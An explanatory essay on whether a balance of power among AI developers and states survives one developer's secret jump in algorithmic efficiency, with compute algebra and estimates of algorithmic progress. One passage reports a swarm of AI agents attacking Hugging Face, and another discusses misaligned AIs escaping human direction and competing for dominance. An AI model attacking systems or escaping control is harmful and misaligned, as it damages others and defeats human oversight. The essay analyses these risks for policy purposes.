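# Does a balance of power among AI developers survive one developer's sudden gain in algorithmic efficiency?

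## What is a multipolar AI balance, and why do some people rely on it for safety?

A multipolar AI balance is a situation in which several AI developers or states are strong enough that none can override the rest. The word "multipolar" comes from international relations, where scholars classify the world by its number of centres of power. For example, three companies are in such a balance if they sell AI models of about the same quality, so that customers can leave any of them for the other two. In a unipolar outcome, one actor can override all the others, as a government could if its AI were able to shut down every rival's data centres while its own stayed out of reach.

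Several plans for getting safely through the arrival of very capable AI rely on a balance of this kind, but a developer's strength depends on two quantities, and outsiders can see only one of them well. The first is computing power, or "compute", meaning the chips that train and run AI models. Compute is hard to hide because the chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A company that learns to train a model as good as last year's on half the chips has doubled its algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute is the product of the two, so a company with 100,000 chips and doubled efficiency has the same effective compute as a rival with 200,000 chips and the old methods. Chips take years to order and install, while algorithmic efficiency can improve much faster and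 in private. An efficiency jump is a large rise in one developer's algorithmic efficiency within weeks or months, through methods that rivals don't know about or can't use.

People fear that such a jump would create a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chose to. A state that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could fire them would have one. The holder need not use the advantage, and might lose it as rivals caught up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) will gain such an advantage, and that even a small lead could grow into one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same event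 as a change in world politics from anarchy, where no state stands above the others, to hierarchy.

### Balances among companies, states and AI systems

Writers on the subject differ on which parties they mean, and a balance at one level can exist within a monopoly at another.

Competition among AI companies is fairly close. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows four closed models at the top of a standard index of model ability on 1 September 2026, followed by four open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Mozilla puts the open models about four months behind.

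AI computing power is unevenly distributed among states. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. The report says that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's performance in GPU clusters, the large groups of chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one. The two estimates may measure different things, so the difference between five to one and nine to one may not show a trend. Chinese developers use a small fraction of the chips but stay within months of the leaders in model quality.

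Segal also worries about the balance between companies and governments. Most knowledge of what the newest models can do is held by the companies that build them, so a breakthrough at one of them could take a government by surprise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a June 2026 essay that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very capable AI, so each needs checks on its power.

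Another kind of balance is among the AI systems themselves, which pursue their own goals, and their human owners matter less. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "unipolar" and "multipolar" in this sense when they ask whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) draws the same contrast and divides the "polytheistic" side into an oligopoly of a few AIs and a "fully diluted" world of countless ones.

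It matters which of these a plan is about. A balance between two American companies does not protect a country that has no advanced AI. Putting copies of one open model on a million people's computers spreads power among people, but every copy has the same flaws. Many AI agents also won't necessarily monitor each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, with individual agents sacrificing themselves for the success of the group. Those agents all came from one company, so the episode is poor evidence about AIs from rival developers, but it does show that having many agents is not enough to create a check.

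### Who relies on a balance, and how

The simplest strategy is to keep many developers in competition. Forethought, a research organisation, examined the alternative of merging all Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). Its paper *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) opposes the merger, mainly because it would concentrate power, but calls the question "very unclear" and its conclusion a best guess. Rival developers have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, and they have to sell good models to the public to keep up, whereas a monopolist could keep the best for itself. Rivals also make it harder for someone to build a secret loyalty into an AI without detection. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes adding a competitor by having middle powers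 build advanced AI together before the world divides into American and Chinese camps, and cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents.

Others rely on wide access to AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, presents a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold that power in a decentralized way. He prefers the second and wants truly general AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that this choice leaves out the option of competing providers. The omission matters because a customer has access only as long as the supplier allows it. Segal notes that the large AI firms could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

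Open weights remove that dependence, since nobody can recall a file others have already downloaded. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, reports that 25 companies and organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favour of open-weight models on 24 July 2026, and that more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Many of the signers have commercial reasons. *Two AI futures to choose from* makes a safety case for the same policy. It contrasts a "Singleton" future with a "Plural" one, in which almost everyone has powerful AI and the spread of capability itself provides the checks and balances. The drawback is that bad actors get the models too, and Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users can often easily remove the safeguards.

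Anthropic and Amodei favour a coalition that leads its rivals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China's developers, which the United States and its allies would secure through tighter controls on chips and a stop to "distillation", the practice of training a model on a stronger model's output. Amodei's June essay describes a coalition of democracies that share chips, defend each other and admit any country willing to meet their standards. Power would be balanced within the coalition, among its member states and between governments and companies, but the coalition would deliberately stay ahead of everyone outside it. Anthropic opposes parity with China because, it argues, a close race would push companies to release models sooner with less testing and make governments afraid to regulate. It also describes the contest as having no finish line. Yet Amodei writes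 that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The lead Anthropic seeks is a third to two-thirds of that gap, and a rival government may see little difference between the two.

The last group relies on deterrence between states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also recommends deterrence, along with cooperation, over racing, but with less confidence, because deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good and would risk military escalation.

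### One draw or many

Most of these strategies are about human abuse of power, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument is about AIs that escape human direction altogether. They suppose that each new AGI has a ten percent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good result. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and humanity will have some very capable allies. The chance that at least one of *N* AIs is aligned is 1 − 0.9^*N*, or 65 percent for ten AIs, 88 percent for twenty and more than 99 percent for fifty.

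On average the two worlds contain the same share of aligned AIs, so the argument holds only if having a tenth of the AIs on humanity's side is much better than a one-in-ten chance of having the only AI on humanity's side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons to think so. People may survive as long as some critical mass of AIs is aligned, even if most are not. And even without a majority, humans could bargain their way into coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

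The arithmetic also treats every AI as an independent draw, which is doubtful because developers borrow each other's methods and some train their models on the output of others'. If a flaw in a common technique makes one AI misaligned, it will probably do the same to many, and then fifty AIs may offer little better odds than one. Adding more AIs could also make things worse. If each has a one in ten chance of being aligned, the chance that ten AIs are all aligned is one in ten billion, so a larger number would be more dangerous if a single misaligned AI were enough to ruin everyone. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* treats this as a question of offence and defence. Where defence is at least as strong as attack, a society of mostly aligned AIs can contain a rogue one, much as human societies contain their criminals. But that comparison assumes that most AIs are well behaved. In the one-in-ten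 case they are not, and humanity would have to rely on bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that many AIs may fight one another, and that a long war none of them can win could destroy humanity as a bystander, even if some of the combatants were on its side. They grant that if persistent conflict is likely enough, a world with one dominant AI might be safer. They tentatively judge that it is not likely enough, but they do not estimate the probability. Their paper also models how a leader's head start and the times needed for attack and defence determine whether one AI dominates or several compete.

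*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also makes an argument that does not depend on the ten percent figure. A single dominant AI has to be right the first time, but with many AIs of similar power, developers can learn from the first failure and correct the second and third. The essay argues that the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) without having seen it or its predecessors, whereas a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well. The strongest reason to doubt the essay's conclusion, which the essay itself gives, is that competition erodes good values. An AI that spends part of its resources on helping people will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth, so a population that starts out mostly aligned may not stay that way.

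### The case for one careful project

Some people would prefer a single AI project to a balance among several developers. Forethought lays out the case for this but decides against it. A merger would end the race among Western developers, and with it some of the pressure to neglect safety. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead over China, which would allow a pause as AI passes from human-level to superhuman. A single project would also probably be more secure, because it would have government protection and spies would have fewer separate systems to target.

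Slowing down is difficult when there are many developers. Amodei's September plan for pacing AI progress needs outside evaluators working inside every leading company, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and finally an understanding with authoritarian governments. Parts of the agreement among companies are legally difficult without government help. A single project with a monopoly could decide to slow down on its own.

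That advantage holds only among the parties that have merged. Forethought expects that China would respond to an American merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the results, so the remaining race could become fiercer. It also thinks regulation could curb much of the racing among separate Western companies. With a single project, safety again depends on one group of managers as well as one AI. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and has seen no plan that comes close to answering this. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress, looks for a middle course, a shared project with a monopoly on AGI, structured to keep its leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

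### What a balance needs, and what a jump does to it

The strategies that rely on a balance all need rivals to be roughly equal, to see each other's progress, and to have time to respond.

Parity means something different in each of them. Competing developers need models close enough in quality that customers and critics have alternatives. Members of a coalition need parity with one another. States that deter one another need only the ability to do serious damage, so a country with weaker AI but good hackers or missiles can still deter the others. An efficiency jump upsets parity because it multiplies the effective compute of every chip its owner already has. If the United States has nine times China's compute, as in Parrack's ratio, and both start with equal methods, a private threefold gain in efficiency on the American side would raise the ratio of effective compute to 27 to one. The same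 gain in China would narrow it to three to one. A jump can therefore help a balance if the weaker side makes it, though Anthropic argues that this is less likely because finding better algorithms itself takes a great deal of compute.

Algorithmic gains are also hard for rivals to see. Satellite images and electricity bills can reveal a data centre, but a better training method may exist only in a company's code and in the heads of a few dozen employees. Rivals would learn of it when a surprisingly good model came out, and the developer could keep the secret by holding the model back. Even if no such gain occurs, the possibility does some harm because nobody can rule it out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists pervasive uncertainty about the balance of power, and the fear of being overtaken, among the technology's destabilizing effects. Amodei's embedded evaluators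 are one attempt to let outsiders see what developers are doing. Another appears in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes hardware that would, among other things, let a state prove to others that an AI system it is developing does not threaten them.

A rival needs time to copy the new method, strengthen its defences or negotiate. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that the leader has to turn its advantage into control before its competitors catch up. If the gap is a matter of months, elections and markets are probably too slow for that, but cyberattacks on competitors' training runs might be fast enough. A sudden efficiency gain leaves rivals less time to respond because they learn of it late and the leader moves faster. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), published by OpenAI, shows how badly military planning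 copes with such speed. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, a decade would bring a century of progress, and navies could lose the ability to hide nuclear submarines before the last of those now planned was first deployed. A state that saw a rival pulling ahead at that rate might decide to attack while it still could, a danger that *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also raises.

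## How does an efficiency gain turn into an advantage over rivals?

Suppose three developers hold 50, 30 and 20 units of computing power and use equally good methods. The largest matches the other two combined. Then the smallest finds a way to get five times as much from every chip and keeps the method private. Its effective compute rises from 20 units to 100, while its rivals still have 80 between them.

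The general rule takes a line of algebra. Let *s* be a developer's share of everyone's effective compute before the jump, and *m* the factor by which its efficiency rises. After the jump it has *ms*, while the others still have 1 − *s*. It outweighs all of them together if *ms* > 1 − *s*, which is the same as

*m* > (1 − *s*) / *s*

For a developer with a 20 percent share, the threshold is 4, so a fivefold gain is enough but a threefold gain isn't. With a 50 percent share, the threshold is 1, so any gain is enough.

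| Share before the jump | Gain needed to outweigh all the others | Share after a fivefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 9 | 36% |
| 20% | more than 4 | 56% |
| 30% | more than 2.3 | 68% |
| 50% | more than 1 | 83% |

The advantage from an efficiency gain depends as much on who makes it as on how large it is. The fivefold gain that gives the smallest developer a narrow majority would give the largest 250 units against its rivals' combined 50. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that make its compute go about 1.2 times as far, sometimes finds one that doubles it, and once in a while finds one worth a factor of ten. If one company held half of all AI compute, a routine 1.2-fold gain would give it more effective compute than all the others combined. A company with a tenth would need one of the rare tenfold gains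 to do the same.

No single company seems to hold half of the compute. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the usual yardstick) and Anthropic probably more than a million. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were also among the five biggest users. Among *n* equal developers, one would need a gain of more than *n* − 1 times to outweigh the rest combined, so with five the gain would have to be more than fourfold. The United States and China are much less evenly matched. At Parrack's ratio of nine to one, the United States already far outweighs China, which would need a private gain of more than ninefold to pull ahead.

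A developer can cross the threshold without gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The rivals' 80 units add up to 80 only if the two rivals pool them, which competitors rarely do. If they don't, the capability ratio, meaning the leader's effective compute divided by a rival's, is 2 for the larger rival and 3.3 for the smaller. Whether a ratio of 2 lets the leader dominate a rival depends heavily on what the leader does with the compute.

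Everything so far also depends on the gain staying private. If all three developers get the new method, they have 250, 150 and 100 units, and their shares are the same as before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point about Chinese and American companies: a trick that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. A partial leak is worse for the balance. If the method leaks only to the largest developer, that developer has 250 units against 130 for the other two combined, which is much more lopsided than when only the small company had the method.

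### From a multiple to months

A factor of five is hard to picture, and it helps to convert it into time. If the whole field's efficiency normally grows *g*-fold a year, then after *t* years of ordinary progress it has grown by *g*^*t*. Setting that equal to *m* gives

*t* = ln(*m*) / ln(*g*)

A fivefold efficiency gain equals about 18 months of ordinary progress if efficiency normally improves threefold a year, and about 11 months if it improves sixfold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses the same kind of conversion for the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It credits the Transformer with a sevenfold gain, against a total gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 20 percent of the total, or nearly two years of progress.

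The slower rate, about threefold a year, comes from that 20,000-fold total. The faster rate is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Because *g* is so uncertain, the estimates in months are rough.

The relevant measure is the clock-time lead, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. This usually differs from the number of months of progress the gain is worth, because the developer may have started behind. In the example, the fivefold jump takes the smallest developer to 100 units, only twice the largest rival's 50, so at threefold growth a year that rival gets there in under 8 months. The 30-unit rival needs 13 months. If the largest developer had made the same jump, its rivals would need about 23 and 28 months.

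Rivals also buy chips. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling every year. If the 50-unit developer tripled its chips every year as well as its efficiency, its effective compute would grow ninefold a year. It would reach the leader's 100 units in a little under four months, but by then the leader would have more.

### What a developer can buy with the gain

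A developer can use extra effective compute to build a better model, run more copies of its existing model, run research experiments, or lower its prices, and the returns on these uses differ a great deal.

Take the better model. Ho and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their results on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then fitted the equation

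*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *C* is capability, *F* is the computing used in training, *b* reflects how good the algorithms are, and *k* comes out at about 0.17. Multiplying *F* by five adds *k* ln(5), or 0.27, no matter how much compute the developer had to begin with. That is about a quarter of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or roughly half a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured for the best models. Even a hundredfold gain would add only 0.77. The slope is uncertain, because it comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, and their slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

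Other data show the same logarithmic pattern. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a hard multiple-choice exam and found that ten times the compute adds a fixed 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer. By that estimate, a fivefold efficiency gain would raise a model's score from 50 percent correct to about 63 percent.

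By contrast, the number of copies a developer can run rises in direct proportion to the gain in running efficiency. If a new method lets a model run on a fifth of the compute, the same chips can run five times as many copies. (A better training method won't always make a model more efficient to run, though Amodei writes that improvements in training or running efficiency usually carry over to the other.) For work that splits into many independent pieces, five times the copies may mean five times the output. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, mention that the number of targets an attacker can hit at once has no obvious upper limit.

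More copies of a model are not a substitute for a better one, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that standard economic models of research add up all researchers in the same units. Such economic models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is wrong for people, it is probably wrong for AIs too. A thousand copies of a model that can't do a task still can't do it, so the leader then needs a better model and has to accept only logarithmic returns on its efficiency gain.

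A small step on a logarithmic scale can still matter a lot. The scale shows how much compute each step takes, but we need other evidence to judge what the step is worth. Ho and colleagues also linked their scale to the "time horizon" that the evaluator METR measures, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. By their fit, the extra 0.27 from a fivefold gain makes the horizon about 2.7 times as long. Amodei guesses that a factor of ten in training might separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD graduate's.

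The third use is research. Epoch AI reports that most of the compute spending at AI companies goes on experiments rather than the final training of released models. If each experiment needs a fifth as much compute, a company can run five times as many. Its research may speed up by much less, though, because people and ideas also limit it.

Finally, the developer can cut its prices. Amodei argues that companies mostly spend the same money to train a smarter model instead, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. Prices for a given quality fall anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks, and cost about a tenth as much to use. A price cut takes customers from rivals, but it also lets them see that something has changed. Rivals get no such warning if the company puts the whole gain into internal experiments.

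### Shared gains and private ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyzes what happens when everyone gets more efficient together. It combines cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one quantity, the performance that a given sum of money buys, and distinguishes two effects of an increase in that quantity.

An efficiency gain makes any given level of performance cheaper, so more people can afford it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same money also buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can do things nobody could do before (the performance effect).

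Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor gains the capability first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is far beyond X. A capability can therefore spread to everybody while the best-funded developer keeps its lead, so cheap copies of last year's models are not proof that nobody can stay ahead.

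Their model initially assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, which isn't true of a private gain. If Capability X takes 90 units of compute with the old methods, none of the three developers in the earlier example has it. If the fivefold gain is public, all three can train the model. If only the smallest developer has the method, it has a monopoly on X. At threefold growth a year, the rival with 50 units would reach 90 after about 6 months, and the rival with 30 units after a year. So when a capability has a sharp threshold, a modest compute ratio can temporarily give one developer a capability that its rivals lack entirely.

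When performance has a ceiling, however, leaders who reach it get little from further gains, and others can catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where software passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s and more compute has been of almost no use since. Fogelson and colleagues point to chess, where any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a better engine is no use for beating humans.

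The value of a lead over rivals depends on whether a contest rewards rank or reaching a fixed level of capability. Both papers have examples of contests where only rank counts, so even a small lead is valuable. In algorithmic trading, a firm with a tiny speed advantage can take most of the profit, and a government contract may go to whichever model scores best. But Fogelson and colleagues note that for some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm is possible once a model passes a fixed level, and further improvement adds little. A rival past that level can still do great damage to a leader with five times as much effective compute. So deterrence between states could survive an efficiency gain that ended close competition between companies.

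A commercial lead can also outlast the technical one. Pilz and colleagues mention that a developer may build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, or use early profits to grow large enough to produce more cheaply than anyone else. A developer could do either even if the efficiency gain did not stay secret for long.

### Gains that grow with scale

The calculations above multiply everyone's compute by the same factor, but some innovations help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) compares small Transformers with small LSTMs, an older kind of network that Transformers replaced, across a range of sizes. To match the Transformers' accuracy at predicting text, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of compute in use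 in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

The Transformer's errors fall faster than the older design's as compute grows. On a chart of capability against the logarithm of compute, an ordinary improvement shifts the line sideways by a fixed distance, but the Transformer makes the line steeper, so its lead over the older design grows with compute. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better ways of normalizing the numbers inside the network, gave about the same benefit at every size, and together they amounted to less than a tenfold gain.

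When an innovation's multiplier grows with compute, publishing it increases the larger developer's lead. Suppose the multiplier is 5 for a developer with 20 units of compute and grows with the square root of compute. A developer with 50 units then gets a multiplier of 7.9, which gives it 395 effective units against the smaller developer's 100. Its lead grows from 2.5 to one to almost four to one, even though both use the same method.

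Compute-rich developers are probably also more likely to find such innovations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts known advances by whether they depend on large amounts of compute, and concludes that the most important ones tend to. In its small-scale tests, the compute-dependent advances gave no benefit or made the model slightly worse. A developer that could run only small tests might try one, see no benefit and drop it. Epoch AI observes that the Transformer-based language model, the study of scaling laws and the reasoning model all came out of Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute.

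However, Epoch AI also suggests that a shortage of chips pushes poorer companies to try risky ideas that save compute, while a company with an enormous training run has more to lose from a failed experiment. The usual example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency matters more for smaller models than for frontier models, so poorer companies may well produce excellent cheap models without producing the best one.

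I find the case for scale more persuasive than not, but the experimental evidence for it is thin. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the paper's conclusions about modern models extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If the pattern holds, the developers who need the smallest gain to outweigh everyone else also benefit most from a given discovery.

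### Where the simple sum goes wrong

"Effective compute" combines many things in one number, and I think the worst distortion comes from multiplying all of a developer's chips by the gain. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* include all the chips a company uses for research, training and serving customers. If a new method speeds up the work on only a fraction *p* of those chips by a factor *m*, the overall multiplier is 1 + *p*(*m* − 1). For the smallest developer in the example to pass its threshold of 4, a fivefold gain would have to apply to more than three quarters of its chips. If it applied to only half of them, the developer would have 60 units instead of 100.

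*GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, defends the concept of effective compute as useful but lists other weaknesses. One is that progress may make existing capabilities cheaper faster than it makes new ones possible. A developer whose discovery only made existing capabilities cheaper could run many copies of its model and offer low prices, but it would not have a better model. Another weakness is that some calculations have to run one after another, so more effective compute doesn't always finish a job sooner.

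Efficiency gains can also combine to less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues tested their improvements one at a time, and the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain. So a rival that steals a method worth a fivefold gain may get less than that from it, because its own methods already provide part of the same benefit. For the same reason, two successive jumps by the leader may be worth less than their product.

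A developer with a more efficient method still needs time to train a model with it. Epoch AI takes three months as a plausible length for a new training run, and rivals keep improving during that time. Pilz and colleagues also warn that developers may use up the good text available for training, which could leave a company with the effective compute for a much larger run but without suitable data for it.

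A developer's capability also varies by task. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test of working out locations from images. A developer that is behind on average might be ahead in hacking or weapons design, which would count for more in a conflict. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "pretraining loss", a common measure of how well a model predicts text, can forecast the model's strength after the first stage of training but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, so a jump in that second stage would not show up in it.

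Developers' physical compute also grows at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If chips follow spending, the ratio between the two companies' compute shifts by a third every year without any new algorithm. That is more than the 1.2-fold efficiency gain that Amodei describes as routine, so when developers are closely matched, an order for chips could matter as much as an ordinary new algorithm.

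## How large and sudden are algorithmic gains, and how much stays private?

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper behind the 20,000-fold figure, found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every 8.4 months, with an uncertainty interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate equals a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency a year, and the interval equals a range of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold.

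Ho and colleagues based their newer estimate, sixfold a year, on how much capability rose with extra compute in Meta's Llama models. They subtracted the effect of compute from the progress of the most capable models and credited the rest, about 0.3 points a year, to algorithms. With their average slope of 0.168 for capability against compute, the annual gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation they use for the slope. The first two give fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1, whose larger versions gained less from their extra compute, gives twentyfold.

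If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 4.6 months. That is just inside the older paper's interval, so the two estimates are weak evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up.

Other methods give very different rates. Ho and colleagues got ninefold a year, with a range from three to 40, when they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their date instead of the most capable ones. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looks at how much less compute later models need to match an earlier one. One commenter objected that Grok and Llama models inflate the result because their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. A later model can match an inefficient one with far less compute even if the best methods haven't improved much.

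Small experiments with published methods give the lowest rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took an open model recipe and an open collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. The largest runs used 10^19 operations (individual calculations), about a ten-millionth of what a very large run uses today. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes improved it 3.7-fold, for a combined gain of 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that large models may gain less from carefully chosen data than small ones do. They also point out that much of the research on model design made bigger training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

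| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.4) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, rebuilt from individual innovations | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Score on ten fairly easy tests, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.9× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined benchmark score | 6× (1–50) |
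| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Combined benchmark score | 9× (3–40) |

A company's own figure may be higher than most of these. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at the calculation behind rumours of tenfold gains a year, using made-up numbers. Suppose a company trains its 2026 model on 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to do as well. The company would report a gain of about 3.3. But if it had trained the new methods on only 10^25 operations, its 2025 budget, the old methods might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. Part of the reported gain comes from the bigger run, because the new methods work better at larger scale. A smaller rival that stole the methods and trained on 10^25 operations would therefore gain only 2.5.

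Some progress doesn't appear in any of these figures. Keeping chips busy gets harder as clusters grow and chips get faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a company could do a lot of clever work just to keep using the same share of its chips' capacity. An outsider would see the company's compute grow but no algorithmic progress.

### A few innovations account for most of the gain

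Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which innovations produced the historical gains. They trained small models with older components in place of modern ones and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for changes they could not test, such as better data, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, compared with the roughly 20,000-fold gain reported in the 2024 paper.

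Accounting for scale closes most of the gap. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM networks grows with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to 352-fold at 2023 compute levels. A change in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multipliers add up, the Transformer accounts for 72 percent of that total.

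The 72 percent is a share of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. The same 352-fold improvement accounts for about 59 percent of the full 20,000-fold gain, and the 2024 paper credited the Transformer with only a fifth. Much of the difference probably arises because the papers compared designs at different amounts of compute, and the Transformer's advantage was smaller on the training runs of its early years. The exact share is uncertain, but the gains seem very concentrated. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling between the two designs by a quarter either way, the Transformer and the rebalancing still made up most of the total.

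The rebalancing of network size and training text shows why a large gain can go unnoticed. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published scaling laws that implied developers should put most of their extra compute into bigger networks and less into more text. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that both should grow equally. The two approaches perform about the same at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, and their results diverge only on larger runs.

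They also show that the measured rate of progress depends on the design used as the baseline. Their example is a series of "mixture of experts" Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each input, with each model trained on more compute than the last. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises about 63 percent a year because the Transformer's advantage keeps growing, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

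A gain's effect on the balance among developers depends on how much it improves on the methods rivals use today. A historical rate of three- or sixfold a year includes a great deal of progress that would not give anybody an advantage, such as the Transformer, which every serious developer already has. The rate therefore does not measure how fast one company can pull away.

Most improvements since the Transformer have been modest enough that a single one would rarely upset a balance of power. Muon is a recent optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to the post on the nature of algorithmic progress, estimates its gain at about twofold, similar to the earlier switch from SGD to AdamW. The reply also reports a gain of more than tenfold, but only on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.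 Developers can get large gains on particular tests more easily than overall.

### Jumps in other technologies

The history of other technologies suggests that large jumps happen but are unusual. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a search of several dozen technological trends for sudden advances worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. It found ten clear cases, including the first nuclear weapons (measured by explosive power per unit of weight), the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and the 1987 discovery of a material that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any before it. The search concentrated on trends where someone suspected a jump, so the share of trends with a jump overstates how common jumps are.

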